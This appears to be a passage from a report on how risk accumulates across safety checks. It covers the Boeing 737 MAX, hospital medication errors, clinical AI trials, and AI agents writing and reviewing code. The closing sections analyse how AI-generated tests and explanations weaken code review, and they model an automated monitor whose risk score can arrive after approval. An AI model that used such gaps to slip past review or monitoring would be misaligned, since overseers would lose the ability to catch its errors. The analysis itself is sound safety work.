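An analyst using STPA can rank scenarios by how bad the resulting accident would be, but the method does not estimate how likely each one is. It deliberately assumes the worst case, so an unsafe control action stays on the list even if the system has a safeguard against it. A hospital with a list of thirty scenarios and money for two improvements needs some idea of both severity and likelihood.

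Analysts can have good reason to leave probabilities out. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random the way worn parts do, so a precise figure can mislead. They describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Carlucci and colleagues likewise declined to rank the hazards they found, because estimates from public documents would have looked more reliable than they were.

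The hospital is in a better position than an outside researcher because it can collect its own data. Without the analysis, it might have gone on counting signatures, but now it could time clinicians on a sample of shifts and record how many outputs they sign without opening the patient's record. These measurements would show how common the manager's scenario is, and the hospital could use them in a simulation to estimate the effect of adding a seventh tool.

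## Approval by increments: the Boeing 737 MAX

The invented hospital's committee kept approving tools based on an outdated figure. Something similar happened during the development of the Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger jet that the FAA certified in March 2017. Boeing made a series of changes to an older aircraft, and people at Boeing and the FAA judged each one acceptable. Two of the new aircraft then crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people aboard.

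Investigators left an unusually full record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examines how the FAA approved the flight controls. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

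### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser at the tail.

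MCAS was meant to act when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. A wing at too steep an angle loses lift, and the aircraft stalls. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the Lion Air flight, on which the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots raised it again with switches on their control wheels, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times, until the pilots no longer fully reversed the movement.

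A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem, and the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser. According to the House committee, the captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention this remedy, so the next crew never learned of it.

The Ethiopian pilots cut electrical power to the stabiliser, but it was already so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the power seems to have been back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

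### How MCAS grew

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to fit larger engines to the 737. The 737 sits low because it was designed in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand. The engines on the previous version cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. In that position, they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high.

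This first caused trouble in a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test. A pilot pulling back on the column must feel smooth resistance, but on the MAX the resistance slackened. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, and when those didn't fix the problem it added MCAS, software that changed the feel of the column by moving the stabiliser. MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, which hardly ever happens on a passenger flight, and it could move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees.

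Test pilots later found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to these conditions. A control surface has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. MCAS could also now act without a high G-force, so a false angle-of-attack reading alone could set it off, which was not true of the original version. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

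MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have reached the original limit and stopped after about 2 seconds. With the new limit it could run for about 9 seconds, which matches the 9- and 10-second movements on the accident flights. It could then start again after the pilots had used their switches, adding to any movement they had not corrected.

An earlier version of MCAS, which Boeing built for a military tanker, had more safeguards. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the column.

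| Date | Decision | Why it seemed acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Boeing modifies the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft | It was quicker, and the 737 was a proven design |
| 2012 | Boeing plans MCAS for high-speed turns | The tanker already had a version |
| March 2016 | Boeing extends MCAS to low speeds and raises its limit | Simulator tests left the hazard rating unchanged |
| March 2016 | The FAA lets Boeing remove MCAS from the crew manual | Boeing said it operated far outside normal flight |
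| December 2016 to January 2017 | The FAA hands Boeing the approval of MCAS safety documents it had kept for itself | One had been accepted, and the other needed only final corrections |

### The assumption about pilots

Boeing relied on pilots to stop MCAS if it activated by mistake. It assumed they would recognise the problem in one second and respond within three more, by which time the stabiliser would have moved only a little over one degree. These times came from FAA guidance for test flights, where the pilot knows what fault is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting them and pointed to a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

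In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing repeated this result in internal documents for years but never gave it to the FAA.

Boeing nonetheless rated a mistaken activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and a major hazard did not require a second sensor. Pilots repeated the simulator tests after the 2016 expansion, and the rating stayed the same. But the NTSB found that the tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that might cause it to move, so the test pilots had no shaking column or conflicting instruments to distract them. FAA guidance was unclear on how manufacturers should account for several alerts at once, one of the gaps that led the NTSB to send the FAA seven recommendations.

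Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than one, because pilots would fully correct each one before the next. In June 2016 an engineer asked whether the repetition was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could end up "in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position, as later happened to both accident crews.

### Certifying the differences

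The FAA certified the MAX as a change to an approved design rather than as a new aircraft. Under its Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer can do this by showing that the changed areas, and any areas affected by the change, meet the regulations. The rest of the design keeps its earlier approval. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and parts of its design still relied on that certification.

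There are good reasons for such a rule. Parts with decades of safe service rarely need a fresh review, and reviewing them again would take engineers away from new parts. Pilots also benefit when a new version works like the old one. Under the system that used this rule, only one passenger had died in an accident on an American airline in more than ten years.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule. The team judged the rule effective for separate changes but inadequate for their cumulative effects, for links between systems and for human behaviour. For example, the angle-of-attack sensor fell outside the review because Boeing had not changed it and MCAS did not affect how it worked. But the sensor did affect MCAS, so a false reading that gave the crew misleading warnings on the previous 737 could also move the stabiliser on the MAX. The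 team recommended that future reviews also cover "areas affecting a change".

Paperwork added to the problem, because many of the documents were revisions of those for the previous 737 and described MCAS in fragments. The safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which had only high-speed values. Boeing added low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. In another case of asynchronous evolution, Boeing never updated the assessment, because it considered high speed the critical case.

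Boeing also wanted the MAX to stay similar to the previous 737 so that pilots could move to it without simulator training, and this shaped the review. Boeing obtained exceptions from some newer rules partly because differences between the versions might confuse those pilots. That reasoning depended on MAX pilots having experience on the older aircraft. But Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer of flight 302 had gone straight to the MAX.

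### Delegated approval

Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, under Organization Designation Authorization. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for five families of Boeing aircraft. The FAA at first delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans, or 87%.

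Most aviation authorities delegate in this way because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the technology. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider delegation inherently unsafe, provided the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA did not stay closely involved with MCAS, and separate groups at the agency received information about it in pieces. The review team believed that fuller FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

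At about 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, Boeing's senior managers approved the more powerful MCAS. At 11:16 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

People inside Boeing also lacked full information. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. In December 2015 an employee authorised to act for the FAA had asked colleagues, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures". The House committee found that Boeing did not investigate such concerns thoroughly, and no rule obliged anyone to pass them on. Employees with this authority were also supposed to try to settle a problem inside the company before taking it to the FAA, under Boeing's procedures.

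In STAMP's terms, several controllers had false process models at once. The software treated a faulty reading as the aircraft's true angle. The Lion Air pilots had not been told about MCAS, and the Indonesian investigators thought the pilots could have mistaken it for the older speed trim system, which moves the stabiliser more slowly. The FAA official who approved the change to the manual had an earlier version of MCAS in mind.

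### Drift, bad design or concealment

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) interpret the case as a form of drift. Commercial pressure led Boeing to make a series of compromises, each of which an assessment found acceptable. This interpretation best explains why so many reviewers missed the danger, since each compared a small change with something already approved. It also fits the steady growth of delegation.

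Other facts fit less well. Drift usually proceeds by small steps, but Boeing quadrupled the limit on MCAS in a single decision. Normalization of deviance also depends on repeated warnings that end without disaster, but the MAX carried no passengers until May 2017, after all these decisions. Barkett and colleagues mention FAA managers who overruled their own engineers, but the cases the House committee describes concern rudder cables and another aircraft's lightning protection.

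A simpler explanation is that Boeing made one bad design decision when it let a single sensor control MCAS. The two sensors' readings differed by about 20 degrees on one flight and 59 on the other, so software that compared them could have detected the fault and stayed off. Boeing's redesign uses both sensors, and the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the independent team that evaluated the redesign. The 2012 simulator result also supports this explanation, because it came more than three years before MCAS gained its extra power, which means some of the danger was there from the start.

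The bad design explains how a broken sensor could lead to a crash, but not how the design got through approval when Boeing had instructed its engineers to remove hazards before relying on pilots. The flaw also limits what the case can prove about accumulated risk. Every tool in the invented hospital was sound by itself, whereas a thorough review of MCAS alone, including its sensor, should have found the fault.

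The evidence for concealment begins in 2013, when Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, if they presented it as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system. This was technically accurate, but it made MCAS look less novel than it was. Boeing replied to the House committee that it had told the FAA about MCAS many times, by name and as something new, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in flight tests. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew of the redesign when he wrote his email, and found it hard to say whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had shown poor judgement.

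The criminal prosecutions ended without a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in return for a deferred prosecution. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in March 2022. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The department and Boeing then reached a new agreement worth more than $1.1 billion, over the objections of many victims' families, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

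Concealment best explains why the manual left out MCAS and why pilots had no training in it. It does not explain why MCAS relied on a single sensor, which Boeing's engineers discussed openly among themselves, or why the FAA gave up its planned review of some documents. Incremental approval also made concealment easier. Because the rule focused on differences from earlier models, Boeing could reduce scrutiny of MCAS by making it sound familiar.

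Lion Air and a repair company also made mistakes. The repair company had supplied a faulty second-hand sensor, and the airline could not prove that its mechanic had tested the installation properly. These failures help explain why the sensor gave wrong readings that day, but sensors of this type fail often enough that the aircraft should have been designed to fly safely with a faulty one.

### The 2020 law and the door plug

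In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and it must check assumptions about human behaviour before delegating certain critical safety findings. The act also required the FAA to revise the process for derivative aircraft so that reviewers consider each change from the perspective of the whole aircraft.

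In August 2024, the FAA issued a rule that resulted from advice about system safety it had received in 2001. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had criticised the agency for not acting on that advice. The act barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, but Congress then exempted two further versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing add other safety features. Supporters of the exemption argued that pilots were safer if all versions of the MAX worked alike. Boeing had made a similar argument about the MAX and its predecessor.

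On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without four bolts, and no one had recorded the removal. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and said the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed.

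This was a manufacturing failure, so it is weak evidence about whether the FAA now reviews new designs better. It is stronger evidence about Boeing's management and the FAA's supervision, which the act was also supposed to improve. A month later, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other staff viewed the company's safety culture differently. It also found that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against employees who do the FAA's work.

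Design review seems to have become stricter. At the end of 2025, the FAA had still not certified the two exempted versions of the MAX, which Boeing had planned to have certified years earlier. But a long review is not necessarily a good one, and part of the delay came from a problem with the engines' anti-ice system.

### Updating an AI system

Vendors change AI systems far more often than Boeing changes aircraft, and an organisation that approves each update by comparing it only with the last version can repeat the errors made in approving the MAX. Suppose the invented hospital's scribe makes a serious error in 2% of notes, and the hospital accepts any update that raises this rate by no more than a tenth. Seven such updates could raise the rate to 3.9%, even though each one passed. The hospital can prevent this by also comparing each update with the version it first approved.

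The lesson about the sensor also applies to the discharge tool. Suppose the tool at first only drafts summaries, and the hospital later lets it send prescriptions straight to the pharmacy. The medication list it reads has not changed, but an error in that list could now reach the patient without a clinician seeing it. A review limited to the new feature and what it affects might not examine the list. The hospital would have to identify what the new feature relies on and check whether it is reliable enough for the new use.

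Reviewing only the differences is harder to justify for a retrained language model than it was for the 737. MCAS was simple, fixed software, and engineers could have found the danger by tracing how a single sensor reading would move the stabiliser. A vendor who retrains a language model to write better summaries may also change how it handles drug names or unusual patients, and nobody can reliably identify an unaffected part of the model that could keep its old approval.

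AI systems are easier to test in some ways. The hospital can run a new version of its scribe on thousands of stored consultations overnight, try it in one clinic first, and go back to the old version if the vendor still offers it. But stored consultations test only the software. Boeing's simulator trials left out the alarms that would accompany a real failure, and the hospital would make a similar mistake if it tested clinicians on one tool's errors in a quiet room, without the distraction of the other five tools.

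## Checks that rely on one another: automation in hospitals

Hospitals were adding automated checks one at a time well before they bought AI tools. In 2013 a 16-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one. The order had passed through a doctor, a pharmacist, a dispensing robot, a bar-code scanner and a nurse. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, interviewed the people involved for his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The software was conventional, but the way people relied on it is relevant to AI too.

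### From the order screen to the bedside

The boy took Septra regularly because of a rare genetic disorder. His doctor first ordered it by weight, in milligrams per kilogram, and a pharmacist asked her to change the order to 160 milligrams, the amount in one tablet. Salber explains in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that the order screen defaulted to the unit last used. The doctor typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the computer recorded 160 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The boy weighed about 38.5 kilograms, so the order came to about 38.5 tablets instead of one.

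The doctor and the pharmacist had already agreed on the dose, so re-entering it probably seemed like a clerical correction. When an overdose warning appeared, the doctor confirmed the order anyway. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a guide on a US government patient-safety website.

At UCSF, a pharmacist had to approve every order before it passed from doctor to nurse, Wachter writes in *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of his book. The pharmacist in this case had asked for 160 and saw 160, so the doctor seemed to have made the correction he wanted. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw the number they expected and missed the unit beside it. The pharmacist also dismissed a warning. *The downsides of automating health care*, by a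 surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2015), reports that the hospital's own investigation found his small pharmacy too busy and prone to distractions.

The approved order went to a $7 million robot that packed tablets into bar-coded wrappers. Its designers had relied on the people upstream to judge whether a dose made sense. Pharmacists had once checked the robot's work, but the hospital dropped that step. Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type quotes the pharmacist's explanation to Wachter: "you're paying so much money because it's so accurate". The robot accurately packed the 38½ tablets on the order.

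The nurse was covering a ward she did not know. She thought the dose was large and considered asking the nurse in charge, who was busy. Then she scanned the first tablet, and the computer confirmed the dose. The scanner could only compare the tablets with the order, but she took its result as evidence that the order was right. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that she wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. The boy was not surprised, because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before his procedure. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

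### How checks lose their independence

UCSF's safety checks would have worked best if each one had assessed the dose independently. But after the pharmacist approved the order, the machines checked only whether the tablets matched it. The nurse seemed to have four confirmations (from the doctor, the pharmacist, the robot and the scanner), but the last two added no information about whether the dose was safe.

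An invented example shows how much protection a hospital can lose this way. Suppose three people check an order in turn, and each misses 10% of errors when working alone. The second and third might miss 50% if they know someone has already approved the order. The first might relax and miss 40%, knowing that two more checks will follow.

| How people check | First misses | Second misses | Third misses | Errors reaching patients, per 1,000 |
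|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each checks as if alone | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Later checkers rely on earlier ones | 10% | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| The first also relies on the later ones | 40% | 50% | 50% | 100 |

In the last row, three checks let through as many errors as one careful person would. The hospital might still count three signatures and believe it had the protection shown in the first row.

Language models can make the same mistakes without exchanging any information, but at UCSF people with quite different knowledge made the same mistake because each could see that someone else had approved the order. Asking the second checker to work out the dose before seeing the first checker's answer might fix this, but hiring a more varied staff would not.

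A check can also stay independent by using different information. UCSF's overdose warning did this by comparing the order with a safe dose. It was the only automated check that gave the right result, but the doctor and the pharmacist both dismissed it.

### Too many warnings

Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many warnings that they become less sensitive to them. In one hospital, the monitors on 66 adult intensive care beds produced more than 2 million alerts in a month. PSNet puts the rate of audible warnings at 187 per patient per day, or about one every eight minutes. Most alerts in ordering systems concern trivial risks, so clinicians are usually right to ignore them, but they get into the habit of ignoring the serious ones too. According to Seegert, the system at UCSF did not distinguish serious errors from minor ones.

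Alerts accumulate much as the invented hospital's tools do. A warning about one drug interaction may be worth having on its own, but each new warning takes some attention away from the others. Alerts are also easier to add than to remove. Vendors fear being held liable if they delete a warning and a patient is then harmed, but it is hard to trace an injury to any one unnecessary alert.

A fatal overdose at DeKalb Medical, a hospital in Georgia, happened in a similar way, though no robot was involved. PSQH's *Case study* describes how a doctor ordered 100 milligrams of the blood-pressure drug amlodipine, ten times the usual maximum, after failing to question another physician's error in the patient's file. The pharmacist also missed the error, despite an alert. The hospital's pharmacy director told inspectors that false alarms may lead pharmacists to override real ones.

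Hospitals can reduce alert fatigue by removing trivial alerts, ranking the rest by severity and letting only the most serious interrupt people. A US Veterans Affairs programme that also trained primary care doctors to manage alerts achieved a small but meaningful reduction. Few studies have measured the harm alert fatigue does, and researchers disagree on how to measure the fatigue itself.

### Did computerised ordering make patients safer?

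Robert Wachter thinks computers have made hospital care safer on the whole, and told UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that patients are "far safer with computers than without them". By his count, a paper order could take up to 50 steps to reach the patient, and illegible handwriting was a hazard. More recently, *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* reported that automating medication work reduced serious errors by 30% to 50%.

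Two early studies found dangers the optimistic forecasts had left out. In *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) studied an ordering system at one American teaching hospital from 2002 to 2004. They surveyed 261 junior doctors, who made up 88% of its users, held 32 interviews and five focus groups, and observed staff. They identified 22 kinds of error that the system made easier. For example, doctors mistook a display of what the pharmacy had in stock for guidance on how much to prescribe. About three quarters of the doctors surveyed reported seeing each kind, and the researchers concluded that these risks arose at least weekly.

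The study relied on doctors' recollections and did not count how many patients were harmed. Critics quoted by American Medical News (2005) objected that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital no longer used it. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, cautioned against applying results from one hospital and one product to the whole industry. But several of the 22 risks arose where computer and paper systems met. For example, staff put reminders to renew antibiotics on paper charts while doctors were working on screen. A test of the software alone could easily miss such risks.

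In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) compared death rates among children transferred to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh in the 13 months before it introduced computerised ordering and in the five months after. The rate rose from 2.8% to 6.57%. After adjusting for other differences between the children, the researchers found that the system was associated with more than three times the risk of death.

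Two other hospitals had different results. Seattle's children's hospital installed the same commercial system, and the death rate in its intensive care unit went from 4.22% to 3.46%, a difference that chance could explain (Del Beccaro and colleagues, 2006). Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found that deaths fell by 20% after Stanford's children's hospital introduced computerised ordering.

Differences in how the hospitals introduced the system offer a plausible explanation. Pittsburgh installed it over six days, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). According to Carr and First's *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (2014), doctors then spent longer placing orders, and the hospital moved drugs from the bedside to the central pharmacy, which delayed treatment. Staff also could not enter orders before a child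 reached the hospital, although a critically ill child may need drugs on arrival. Seattle had prepared standard sets of orders for intensive care, so its doctors could request common treatments quickly.

All three studies compared death rates before and after the change, so something else may have affected them. Pittsburgh's second period was also short and did not cover the same seasons as the first. Still, the same product had such different results in Pittsburgh and Seattle that it is hard to blame the software alone.

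### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known failure of a clinical prediction tool looks more like the result of a weak product than of accumulated dependence on AI. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It identified sepsis that clinicians had not treated promptly in just 183 patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

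Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by then. Any of them could have found the problem by testing the model on its own patients, without considering what else was on the ward. The model raised eight alerts for every true case, which also added to everyone's alert fatigue.

Even a weak model can be useful if the right person receives its warnings. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at a Cleveland hospital to ordinary care or to care in which doctors and a pharmacist saw alerts from Epic's model. The pharmacist could act on an alert at once. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for ordinary care. This was a single small trial, and emergency patients differ from the hospital-wide group in Michigan, so it doesn't contradict the 2021 result.

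Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It changed the model's definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' records before relying on it. The Michigan figures are therefore for the earlier version. Local training also means that the model's accuracy may differ between hospitals, so a good result at one is weaker evidence that the model works well at another.

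### Recent trials of clinical AI

Some of the strongest evidence that AI can help comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this arrangement or to one in which an AI system first scored each image. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks available to them. In results published in 2025, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. The AI group had a similar rate of false alarms and required 44% less reading work.

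Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's 2026 results address part of this concern by counting interval cancers, which are those found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was no worse, and it did.

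Those results are encouraging because MASAI removed a human check and tested the system that remained. A radiologist who knows that the AI has scored an image as low-risk might well look less carefully, and experiments give some reason to expect this. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on language models in medicine, cites one in which radiologists misclassified mammograms after receiving wrong suggestions from a supposed AI system. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* notes that incorrect AI prompts have reversed correct diagnoses in radiology and pathology. If the Swedish radiologists did look less carefully, the AI's benefits were enough to make up for it. The experiments measure how people respond when the AI is wrong, whereas the trial also reflects how rarely that happens.

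AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes, have had more modest results. Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to neither. One scribe reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Doctors occasionally found clinically significant mistakes in the drafts, such as omissions. The trial lasted two months, so it could not show whether doctors would still read the drafts carefully after two years.

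In message drafting, AI writes a reply to a patient's question and the doctor edits or approves it. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with 18 such drafts and planted errors in four of them. Only one doctor dealt with all four errors, and between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. The experiment was small, and doctors may be more careful with real patients, though they are also likely to be busier. Still, the results suggest hospitals should not assume doctors will catch most errors in the drafts they review.

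### Several tools at once

Each of these trials compared ordinary care with one kind of AI tool or with two competing products, and none tested several tools together. Participants may have used other software, but the researchers did not vary it, so the results cannot show whether a tool's effect depends on the other software in use.

There are good reasons to expect that it sometimes does. Suppose a scribe in the invented hospital leaves a dose change out of a clinic note. The message-drafting tool then uses that note to answer the patient's question about the dose, and the discharge tool copies the old dose into its summary. A doctor who compares the summary with the note and the message finds the same dose in all three. They agree because both tools took the dose from the note, much as the UCSF tablets matched the order.

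A hospital could test for such effects by randomly assigning its clinics to four groups, with the scribe, the message-drafting tool, both or neither. Suppose it then counted these errors per 1,000 appointments:

| | No message tool | Message tool |
|---|---|---|
| No scribe | 10 | 9 |
| Scribe | 9 | 12 |

These figures are invented. Each tool prevents one error per 1,000 appointments when a clinic uses it alone, so separate trials would favour both tools. Using both causes two more errors per 1,000 appointments than using neither. The interaction is the effect of the message tool in clinics with the scribe minus its effect in clinics without the scribe, or (12 − 9) − (9 − 10) = 4 errors per 1,000 appointments. A real trial might find no interaction, or that each tool catches the other's mistakes.

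Testing all six of the hospital's tools this way would take 64 groups, which is impractical. The hospital could start with pairs in which one tool reads what the other writes, but this would miss some problems. The hospital's shortage of checking time, for example, appeared only with the fourth tool.

### Which harms came from combination

The hospital cases support the argument about accumulation to different degrees. The sepsis model's poor accuracy in Michigan was a fault in one product that a better review would have found. The Pittsburgh results suggest that the product fit badly with the hospital around it, if it caused the deaths at all. Only one major product was new there, so the case is evidence that context matters, not that danger accumulated across several tools.

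Alert fatigue is the clearest example of accumulation. Many of the warnings are useful individually, but people ignore them because there are too many, and removing any one would hardly help. The problem developed without AI, and a very accurate AI system could reduce it by replacing many crude warnings with a few good ones.

The UCSF overdose involved both a fault in one system and weaknesses in the checks around it. The order screen let a doctor enter a dose in the wrong unit without noticing, and a review of that screen alone could have found this design fault. The error reached the boy because the hospital had also removed the check on the robot, overloaded its staff with warnings and given the nurse a scanner that seemed to settle her doubts. Fixing the default unit would have prevented this overdose, but other wrong orders could still have reached patients through the same weaknesses.

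## Independent review: what happens when AI writes and checks the software

At UCSF, several people and machines let the same wrong order through because each relied on someone else's earlier check. Software companies also use a series of checks. A programmer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, automated tests run on it, and then, in a step called code review, another programmer reads the code and decides whether to add it to the shared codebase. AI agents now write much of the code, many of the tests and the explanations that reviewers read, and often the review comments too. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

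### What makes a review independent

Suppose the invented hospital asks an AI agent for a program that calculates children's doses from their weight. The agent assumes every weight is in kilograms, but one clinic records pounds. A 20-kilogram child there is recorded as 44 and gets 2.2 times the right dose. The agent also writes the tests, all in kilograms, and a clear explanation of how many milligrams the program gives per kilogram. The program passes every test, and the explanation describes the code accurately.

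A reviewer with different information, such as the clinic's records, could catch this error by noticing five-year-olds who apparently weigh as much as teenagers. A reviewer with different assumptions might ask which unit each clinic uses, whereas a second AI with similar training could assume kilograms again. The reviewer also needs enough time to look and the power to refuse the change, because a fault they notice but cannot block still reaches patients.

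AI can weaken all four conditions. When one agent writes the code, the tests and the explanation, the reviewer is relying on a single source of information for all three. In *From Vibes to Outages*, a talk for engineers, Kalache (2025) listed "AI-generated tests that mirror flawed logic" among the problems of AI-assisted programming. This was a practitioner's observation rather than a measurement.

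Writers and reviewers can also come to share assumptions. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. One interviewee's team had written instructions for its AI reviewer and wanted people to use them when building the code too. This makes the code more consistent, but a mistake in the instructions would affect both the code and the review.

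Reviewers have less time for each change when the volume of code grows. The typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At 8 hours a week, a reviewer can spend 24 minutes on each pull request if there are 20, but only 12 minutes if there are 40.

Reviewers usually still have the formal power to refuse, but it has become harder to use. One interviewee complained that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". In the survey, 42% of respondents felt pressure to review faster more often than they had before AI-assisted programming, and 13% felt it less often. Some companies have gone further. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction to AI agents at the software company StrongDM that people must not review the code at all.

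These are perceptions, and only about 300 people answered most of the questions comparing code review before and after AI. About 9% of the developers who received the survey took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

### Six linked functions

In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), an analyst divides the work into functions, such as writing or reviewing code, and describes each one. A function may have an input, an output, a precondition, resources it uses up, controls that regulate it, and time limits. The output of one function can supply any of the others to another function, so ordinary variations in one can spread to the next. The analyst asks what happens if several functions perform at the poor end of their acceptable range at once.

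In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues analyzed a generic AI developer using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine whether well-designed controls could degrade through normal use. Their FRAM model has six functions.

| Function | Who performs it | How the output can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Developing software with an agent | Developer | From precise instructions to vague ones, with approvals given unread |
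| Generating and running code | AI agent | From sound code to subtly wrong code with a convincing explanation |
| Adding changes to the codebase | Automated tests, AI reviewer, human reviewer | From close examination to quick approval |
| Monitoring the agent | Automated monitor, human analysts | From a timely warning to a late or missing one |
| Providing computers and logs | Infrastructure team | Assumed stable |
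| Setting policies and permissions | Safety team, managers | Assumed stable during one task, but can drift over months |

Much depends on the code reviewer, who must weigh the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the company's rules and the monitor's risk score. The monitor examines each session after it ends, so its score may arrive after the reviewer has approved the change.

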